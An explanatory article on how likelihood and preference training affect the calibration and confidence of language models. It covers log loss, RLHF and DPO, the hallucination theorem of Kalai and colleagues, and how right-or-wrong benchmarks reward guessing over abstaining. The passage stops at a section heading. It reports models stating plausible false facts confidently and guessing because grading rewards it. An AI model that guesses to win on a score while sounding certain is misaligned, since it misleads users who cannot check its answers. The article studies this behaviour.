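# How likelihood training and preference training affect the fluency and confidence of language model answers

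## How language models are trained and how confidence is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses them to write, one small piece at a time. To build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers first train a model to predict existing text from a very large collection. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements of which answers people prefer. Both kinds of training affect how smoothly an answer reads, how firmly it presents its claims, and whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. A smooth, firm and consistent answer can still be wrong, but a reader who cannot check it may have little besides these qualities to judge it by.

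### Next-token training and log loss

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or word pieces. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, sets out. Next-token likelihood training adjusts the model so that existing text gets a high probability. In practice developers minimize a quantity called log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next, added up over the text:

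$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and each city name is one token. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that token is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.61 at 0.01, and infinite at 0.

Real collections of text contain mistakes, so suppose that 80% of the texts that begin this way go on with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". The average loss then depends on how the model splits its probability between the two cities:

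| Probability given to "Canberra" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 |

The loss is lowest at 0.80, the real frequency. Whatever the real frequencies are, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match them. If $q$ is the real frequencies and $p$ is the model's probabilities, the average loss equals $H(q) + D_{KL}(q \| p)$. The term $H(q)$ is the entropy of the text, the part that no model can predict. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(q \| p)$, measures how far $p$ is from $q$. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

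*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution that the outcomes really follow, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The paper treats scores as quantities to maximize, whereas machine learning reverses the sign and minimizes a loss. Log loss is the logarithmic score, a standard strictly proper rule, with its sign reversed. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes this connection explicitly. The forecasting site Metaculus also grades its human forecasters with the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

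Not every sensible-looking score is proper. Suppose a forecaster is paid, in dollars, the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. In the 80/20 case, an honest report earns her 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 dollars on average, while a report of 100% for "Canberra" earns her 0.80. This score therefore rewards exaggeration, which log loss would penalize.

Log loss, however, rewards a model for matching the frequency of text, whether or not the text is true. If 20% of the texts that name Australia's capital say "Sydney", a model gets the best possible score by giving "Sydney" a probability of 20%, and it will then write that false answer one time in five. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as a reason for training models further. They point out that developers may want a model to represent a misconception that half of all people hold,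 but not to assert it in half of its answers.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token on a large corpus, and it continues text more readily than it answers questions. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and a note about the calendar for 2009.

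Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained model into something like an assistant. It continues next-token training with the same loss, but on example answers to questions, written by people or, nowadays, often by other models. Developers usually leave the question's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers, not questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods were later used for ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations.

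Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict each token of example answers, without comparing better answers to worse ones. Preference training uses such comparisons to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Ranking two answers is often easier than writing a good one, as Rafailov and colleagues note, so comparisons are cheaper to collect.

### From comparisons to a reward

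The contractors who worked on InstructGPT also ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. On these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a language model whose output layer they had replaced so that it gives an answer a single score. The score, $r$, connects to the raters' choices through a logistic function:

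$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, raters should be equally likely to prefer either answer. If A leads by one point, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them. This means you can't tell how good an answer is from its score alone.

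Developers also fit the reward model with log loss, a strictly proper score, but they fit it to raters' choices, so it predicts which answer a rater will prefer. Correctness affects its scores only as far as raters notice it and care about it. If raters picked the more firmly worded of two answers 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model would score that answer about one point higher, whichever of the two was true.

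In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The quantity to maximize is the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the model after SFT:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

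Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, without the penalty the model could drift towards odd text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. When training InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers applied the penalty at every token and mixed in some of the original next-token training to limit the loss of other skills.

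This objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

A hypothetical example shows how strongly $\beta$ matters. The starting model gives a cautious answer 70% of the time and a firm one 30% of the time, and the reward model scores the firm answer one point higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the firm answer's probability rises to about 54%. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it rises to 76%, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 to more than 99.9%. A one-point gap means that roughly a quarter of raters' choices go against the firm answer, yet under a weak penalty the model gives that answer almost every time. Because the reward has shifted the optimal probabilities away from the frequencies in any body of text, the argument that log loss rewards honest probabilities does not apply to them.

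Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula above and solve it for the reward. That gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the starting probability of an answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains goes straight into the logistic formula, and the resulting loss contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply:

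$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each update makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones and gives the most weight to pairs the model still orders wrongly. Lambert warns that both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further, because the loss depends only on the margin between the two. Some probability may then move to text that appears in neither answer, though it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

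Training now involves more steps than it did for InstructGPT. According to Lambert, by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. In most of the popular public datasets for DPO and similar methods, the ratings come from a strong language model instead of people.

### Fluency, assertiveness and accuracy

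Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and he objects to critics who conclude that it is therefore superficial, since the way someone presents information affects what a reader can do with it. Style has several parts, though, and it helps to keep them apart. Consider one false claim in three tones:

- "I'm not certain, but I think the capital of Australia is Sydney."
- "The capital of Australia is Sydney."
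- "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as any atlas will confirm."

All three are wrong. All three are also fluent, meaning smooth and easy to read. They differ in assertiveness, which is how firmly a text presents its claims as fact. The cautious version opens with hedges, words or phrases that signal uncertainty, and a reader who notices them has a reason to look the matter up. The version with the atlas adds a claim of support that does not exist. Accuracy can also come without fluency: "Of the Australia, capital it is Canberra" is clumsy, quite assertive and true. (Fluency in this sense is a matter of reading ease; typicality, or how predictable a text is to a reference language model, is a separate measurement.)

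### Three measures of confidence

Assertiveness belongs to the text on the page. Confidence is a number, and researchers obtain it in different ways that need not agree.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read off the token probability, the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the probabilities for A, B, C and D add up to nearly one. Open questions are harder because one answer has many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the capital of France, which a model might give as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave these strings probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15, no single string would have more than 0.40, although the total probability of answering Paris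 would be at least 0.75.

Sampled confidence avoids this problem by counting answers with the same meaning together. A researcher asks the model the same question many times, sampling each answer from the model's probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues then use another language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. They take the most common answer as the original model's prediction and its share of the replies as the confidence, so if seven out of ten replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. Repeated sampling is also relevant to consistency, which is agreement within an answer, between repeated answers, or between answers to rewordings of a question.

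Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, in words or as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this verbalized confidence and prompts models to follow each answer with a score from 0 to 10. The model generates the score as text, just as it generates the answer, so the score need not agree with the token probabilities or with the share of repeated answers. For example, a model could name Sydney in six replies out of ten and write "Confidence: 9" under each of them, which would make its sampled confidence 0.6 and its stated confidence 0.9. An answer with no stated confidence can still read as certain, as the plain sentence about Sydney does.

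### Calibration and its error

Each of these numbers is well calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. A model that reached the lowest possible log loss would have calibrated next-token probabilities on text like its training text, because each probability would equal how often that token really comes next in that context. That alone would not guarantee that its sampled or stated confidence was calibrated.

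The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, \big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the 90% group is 45/60, or 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. Accuracy in the 60% group is 24/40, or 60%, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

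The ECE ignores direction, so nine points of overconfidence and nine points of underconfidence give the same value. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. If 30 of the 40 less confident answers had been right instead of 24, that group would have been underconfident by 0.15, and the ECE would be 0.15. If all 100 answers were then put into one group, the two errors would nearly cancel. Average confidence would be 78% and accuracy 75%, so the ECE would drop to 0.03. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version of the measure instead of fixed groups.

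A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 69 of its hundred answers right. If it had reported 69% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would have been no help in finding the 31 mistakes. Leng and colleagues also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which does measure this. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The original model, with its 90% and 60% groups, has an AUC of about 0.58. Reporting 69% for every answer would lower it to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

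## Why next-token training yields plausible false answers

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew, and to give just the day and month. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, open with this case. It is an example of what AI researchers call a hallucination, a statement that is plausible and false. Each date came in the requested format and without a hedge, so someone who had asked only once would have had no reason to doubt it. (Asking again would have supplied one, and a later section takes up disagreement between repeated answers.)

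Longer answers can go wrong in the same way. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three sound like titles of real dissertations in his field, but Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

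The paper makes two claims about plausible false answers. It proves that a model trained to match a body of text will make certain errors even if every sentence in that text is true. It also argues that these errors survive later training because developers compare finished models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which makes a model that guesses look better than one that abstains. This second claim, unlike the first, depends on what developers and models actually do.

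### From writing text to judging it

The proof compares writing with an easier task, telling valid text from errors. Imagine a test made up half of valid examples, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half of plausible errors, drawn at random. A program has to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can take this test if one reads off the probability it gives to each item and calls the item valid when that probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does badly on the test must also write errors:

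$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items that the model labels wrongly on the test. The letters stand for "Is it valid?".
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid texts and of plausible errors. The threshold for calling a text valid is a probability of $1/|E|$.
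- $\delta$ is a calibration error. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text that they make up.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the model's training data, and we ignore leap years, there is one valid date and there are 364 errors. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date as invalid. This label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound on the model's error rate is therefore at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

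The factor of 2 arises in both ways of failing the test. If the model classifies an error as valid, it assigns that error a probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore generates the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test, where its share is $1/(2|E|)$. Now suppose the model classifies valid texts as invalid, and these texts make up 30% of real text and therefore 15% of the test. If $\delta$ is close to zero, about 30% of what the model generates must also come from texts below the $1/|E|$ threshold. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, which is very little because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability. Nearly all of the 30% therefore consists of errors.

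The bound doesn't force every model to make false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a co-author's talk about the paper, Vempala (2025) raises an apparent counterexample: a model that always says "I don't know" fails the test too, but makes no false statements. If real text states the birthday, this model puts all its probability on a phrase that real text doesn't contain there, so its $\delta$ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

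So the theorem applies only to models with a small $\delta$, and next-token training produces such models. Suppose a model gives the texts above the threshold a total probability of 70%, when they make up 60% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down a little, and the others up to compensate, would lower the log loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is exactly the slope of the loss under this kind of scaling. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. This is a weaker condition than a low expected calibration error, since it concerns a single threshold. (The next section covers how well calibrated base models turn out to be when researchers measure them.)

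In the birthday example, training with log loss pushes the model to spread probability evenly over 365 dates. That spread accurately reflects what the model has learned, but the single date the model samples from it reads like a known fact.

The proof applies to any model fitted closely enough to a body of text. It doesn't depend on predicting one token at a time or on the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

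### Facts that appear once

The bound links false answers to whatever makes valid text hard to recognize. Large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. Birthdays follow no pattern, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, compares learning them to learning from pet photographs labelled with each pet's birthday. A program could learn to tell the cats from the dogs, but it could not work out a birthday from a photograph, however much computing power it had. A language model does learn the format of a birthday from the many in its training text, so its wrong answers are well formed.

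Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will meet a question about a birthday it has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, the chance that the next birthday statement concerns someone missing from the corpus is about 20%. Intuitively, a person who appears only once could easily not have appeared at all, so a large number of such people implies that many others are missing.

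The theorem allows the model to perfectly memorize every fact it has seen once. The number of such facts only indicates how many others are missing from the corpus, and the errors fall on the missing ones. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them, about 20% of the questions will have answers that the model has never seen. When it gives a date for one of these, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

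The precise result holds with a probability of at least 99%, for facts that are random and independent of each other:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data, $N$ is the number of examples, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The third term makes the bound depend heavily on $N$. With 100 million examples and $\delta$ at zero, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples the guaranteed rate falls to about 8%, and with a thousand there is no guarantee. The paper's rule that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% errors therefore applies to very large corpora, which are what developers use.

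A calibrated model can get close to this floor. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple method that memorizes every answer in the training data, says "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most slightly above 20%. The method can't abstain more often without losing its calibration. If the writers of the training text mostly state birthdays rather than say they don't know them, a base model trained on that text will mostly state birthdays too.

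Most facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. Someone's native language is fairly easy to guess from the country they grew up in, and a model can use such patterns to answer questions it has never seen. Models also seldom get facts wrong that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. The floor should matter most for details of people, places and publications that few texts mention, which are also the details readers are least likely to know already.

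Other false answers come from the model's own limits. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The information is in the question, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells out the word and reliably finds the one D. An older example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". It must therefore choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Better models have removed errors of this kind. Longer reasoning won't supply a birthday that was never in the training data, though a web search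 might.

### Why guessing pays on a test

Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" to questions about obscure birthdays. Vempala sees no reason it couldn't reduce the error rate to zero. The second half of the paper argues that the usual tests encourage models to guess instead.

Most tests of language models, known as benchmarks, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a wild guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. The score also doesn't depend on how firmly the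 model words its guess.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score each answer from 1 to 10, and they suspect that an admission of ignorance would score lower on its rubric than a fair answer that contains a false claim. Several benchmarks use language models as graders, and these graders may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as right.

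Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to tell the model the price. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the chance of being right is above some threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With this penalty, a model whose chance of being right is $c$ can expect a score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

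which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. For a model that is 60% sure, the results are:

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The preprint gives the cost at a threshold of 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

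India's entrance examinations for engineering and medicine use or have used penalties for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. One of the proposal's two additions is to state the penalty in the instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will score better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will score better under others, so developers have no agreed target. If the penalty is stated, a single model can be best at every confidence threshold by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Anyone can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

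The other addition is to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Researchers have published many separate tests for hallucination, but a model that does well on one of them and abstains on everything else will still rank low on the main leaderboards.

### Evidence that tests reward guessing

OpenAI's summary illustrates the problem with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

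| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order, with gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring 20.7 per hundred questions and o4-mini about 20.3. With a full-point penalty, the scores would be −4 and −51, and both models would score below one that always said "I don't know". Even gpt-5-thinking-mini therefore answers more often than a one-point penalty would justify. When it answers, it is right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini.

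SimpleQA is hard by design, so these error rates are a poor guide to how often models get everyday questions wrong. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company hired people to write 4,326 questions, each with a single indisputable answer that doesn't change over time. Most of the questions also had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly. The test therefore leans towards the obscure facts on which the theorem predicts errors.

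The figures also don't show that grading made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in age and training as well as in how often they abstain. The table shows only that a developer who chose between them on accuracy would pick the one with far more false answers. Whether accuracy grading explains the behaviour of released models depends on how much developers train and select for benchmark scores, which the preprint doesn't measure. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical.

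The same incentive could act more directly through training than through leaderboards. If the program that checks answers during reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, training rewards guessing. A later section covers rewards that also take account of a model's confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that preference training contributes too, because reward models learn raters' preference for confident answers. The section on human raters discusses how strong that preference is.

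A test of the incentive argument must keep the model fixed and change only the instructions. The researchers did this for the later version of their work, published in *Nature* in 2026, and described the design in the code notes, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*. Four frontier models (among the most capable of their time) answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about when to abstain. A language model grades the answers with SimpleQA's standard prompt, and the researchers repeatedly resample the results to judge whether differences could be due to chance. Because each model gets the same questions each time, a change in its error rate can be attributed to the instructions. Fewer errors under a stated penalty would mean that some false answers are guesses the model can withhold when told to. If the errors stayed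 the same, the problem would be that the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model that often declines to answer can still get many of its remaining answers wrong. In 2025 OpenAI ran its hallucination tests on Anthropic's Claude models, which declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI read this as a sign that the models are aware of their uncertainty, but their accuracy was still low on the questions they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more false answers. All the models had to work without tools such as web browsing, which would have helped with many of the questions.

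### Whether false answers are inevitable

The theorem applies only to models that stay calibrated to their training text, although people sometimes take it as proof that all language models will always hallucinate. As a simple counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. OpenAI also notes in its summary that false answers are avoidable because models can abstain.

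The counterexample is weak, though, because it only shows that a system can avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions, which nobody doubts. The open question is whether a model that answers almost anything can learn to abstain on questions it would get wrong without also abstaining on many it would get right. OpenAI suggests that this may be easier than answering correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. But the models people use mostly resemble the second one, so the example also suggests that knowing when to abstain may be hard for them.

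*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that hallucination is built into the transformer, which produces coherent continuations whether or not anything supports them. On this view, better incentives would change how false answers look, but only an added component that checks claims could remove their cause. The two sides agree on more than the paper suggests, since Kalai and colleagues also prove that matching text produces errors. They disagree about what later training can do. One could train a transformer to reply "I don't know" to everything, so the claim that no incentive could remove false answers is too strong. A weaker claim, that incentives alone won't produce a model that is both widely useful and free of false answers, is compatible with everything Kalai and colleagues prove. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* takes a position between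 the two, arguing that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some false answers and that grading adds to them.

Letting a model search for facts reduces false answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but doesn't eliminate them. When a search finds nothing useful and answers are graded only as right or wrong, the model still scores better on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. Search also doesn't prevent errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

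The theorem has two limits when applied to real answers. First, it assumes that all training text is valid. Kalai and colleagues expect false statements in the text to make the problem worse, but they don't treat this case formally. Their expectation is plausible, since models do repeat common misconceptions. Second, the bound is weak when valid answers are about as numerous as errors. For a true-or-false question, $|V|/|E|$ is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, and Kalai and colleagues use a separate theorem for multiple choice.

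The theorem also treats every text as either valid or an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout, and a hedged falsehood counts the same as a firm one. It doesn't account for ambiguous questions either. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be true and still useless. The theorem explains why a model's answer about an obscure fact is likely to be false, but it doesn't explain the answer's tone.

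### Error and abstention rates of current models

Some evaluators have begun to penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer raises the score, a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the proposal above. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

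By early September 2026 the leading scores were much higher. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43 on its results page, *AA-Omniscience*. The company also includes the benchmark as one of ten tests in its general Intelligence Index. Developers cite that index when they release a model, so including the benchmark is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

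Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all the answers that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions. On the SimpleQA figures above, o4-mini would have a rate of 99% (75 out of 76) and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33% (26 out of 78). The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, so it can be high even for a model that makes few mistakes overall. The lowest rate in September 2026, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That fits OpenAI's remark that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits, though a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

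Larger models with more knowledge have not always abstained more often. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a news report from spring 2026, found that GPT-5.5 showed more knowledge than its peers on this benchmark but gave wrong answers more often and abstained less often.

The September scores allow a rough estimate of how often the newest models give wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a main score of 43. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, then about 24% of the model's answers were wrong, and about 9% were partial answers or abstentions. GPT-6 Astra was outside the top three for accuracy, where third place was 65%, so by the same arithmetic it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly. Both models are far more accurate than those of a year earlier, but Claude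 Fable 5.1 still gave a wrong answer to about seven in ten of the questions it didn't get right.

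## Calibration before and after preference training

The theorem in the previous section applies to models whose probabilities match the text they learned from. Calibrated sampled confidence would be more helpful to users, because the share of replies that agree would match how likely the answer is to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested for this in 2025. Base models came very close when they answered without reasoning first, but many of the assistants built from such models gave the same answer far more often than it was right.

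### Measuring agreement between replies

To measure sampled confidence, the researchers put five solved examples before each question and sampled 50 replies. A second language model grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". For mathematics, a simple program compared the final results instead. The model under test counted as right if the largest group matched the reference answer. The researchers calculated the calibration error from the results on up to 10,000 questions from a dataset.

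They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the school word problems from GSM8K, and the mostly competition-level mathematics from OpenMathInstruct-2. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, because small models get more questions wrong but also spread their replies over more answers.

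### Why log loss favours calibration

Next-token training never groups answers by meaning, so this result needs an explanation. Take all the questions on which a model has a sampled confidence of 70%, and suppose it is right on only 60% of them. One could lower its confidence by multiplying the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by a factor $e^{\tau}$, with $\tau$ below zero, and rescaling the rest. If $c$ is the confidence and $a$ the accuracy, the average log loss changes by

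$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\,\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this curve is $c - a$, or 0.10, so decreasing $\tau$ slightly reduces the loss. The best factor is about 0.64, which brings the confidence to exactly 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 per question. Some adjustment can lower the loss unless confidence already equals accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version, that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with one factor for each level of confidence, would lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues used a similar argument for their $\delta$, with a cruder adjustment.

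The proof doesn't show that training will find the adjustment. To argue that it will, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every easy improvement. They argue that this adjustment is easy if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its own replies would divide among the possible answers. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right. They prove only weaker versions of these steps and call the full argument a conjecture.

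They also tested this by attaching a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and training it to output the original model's distribution of answers to GSM8K questions directly. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter learned this well and poorly calibrated where it learned badly, which was mostly when the original model had reasoned step by step. This is decent support, but it comes from one model family and one dataset.

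The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Base, SFT and DPO versions of one model

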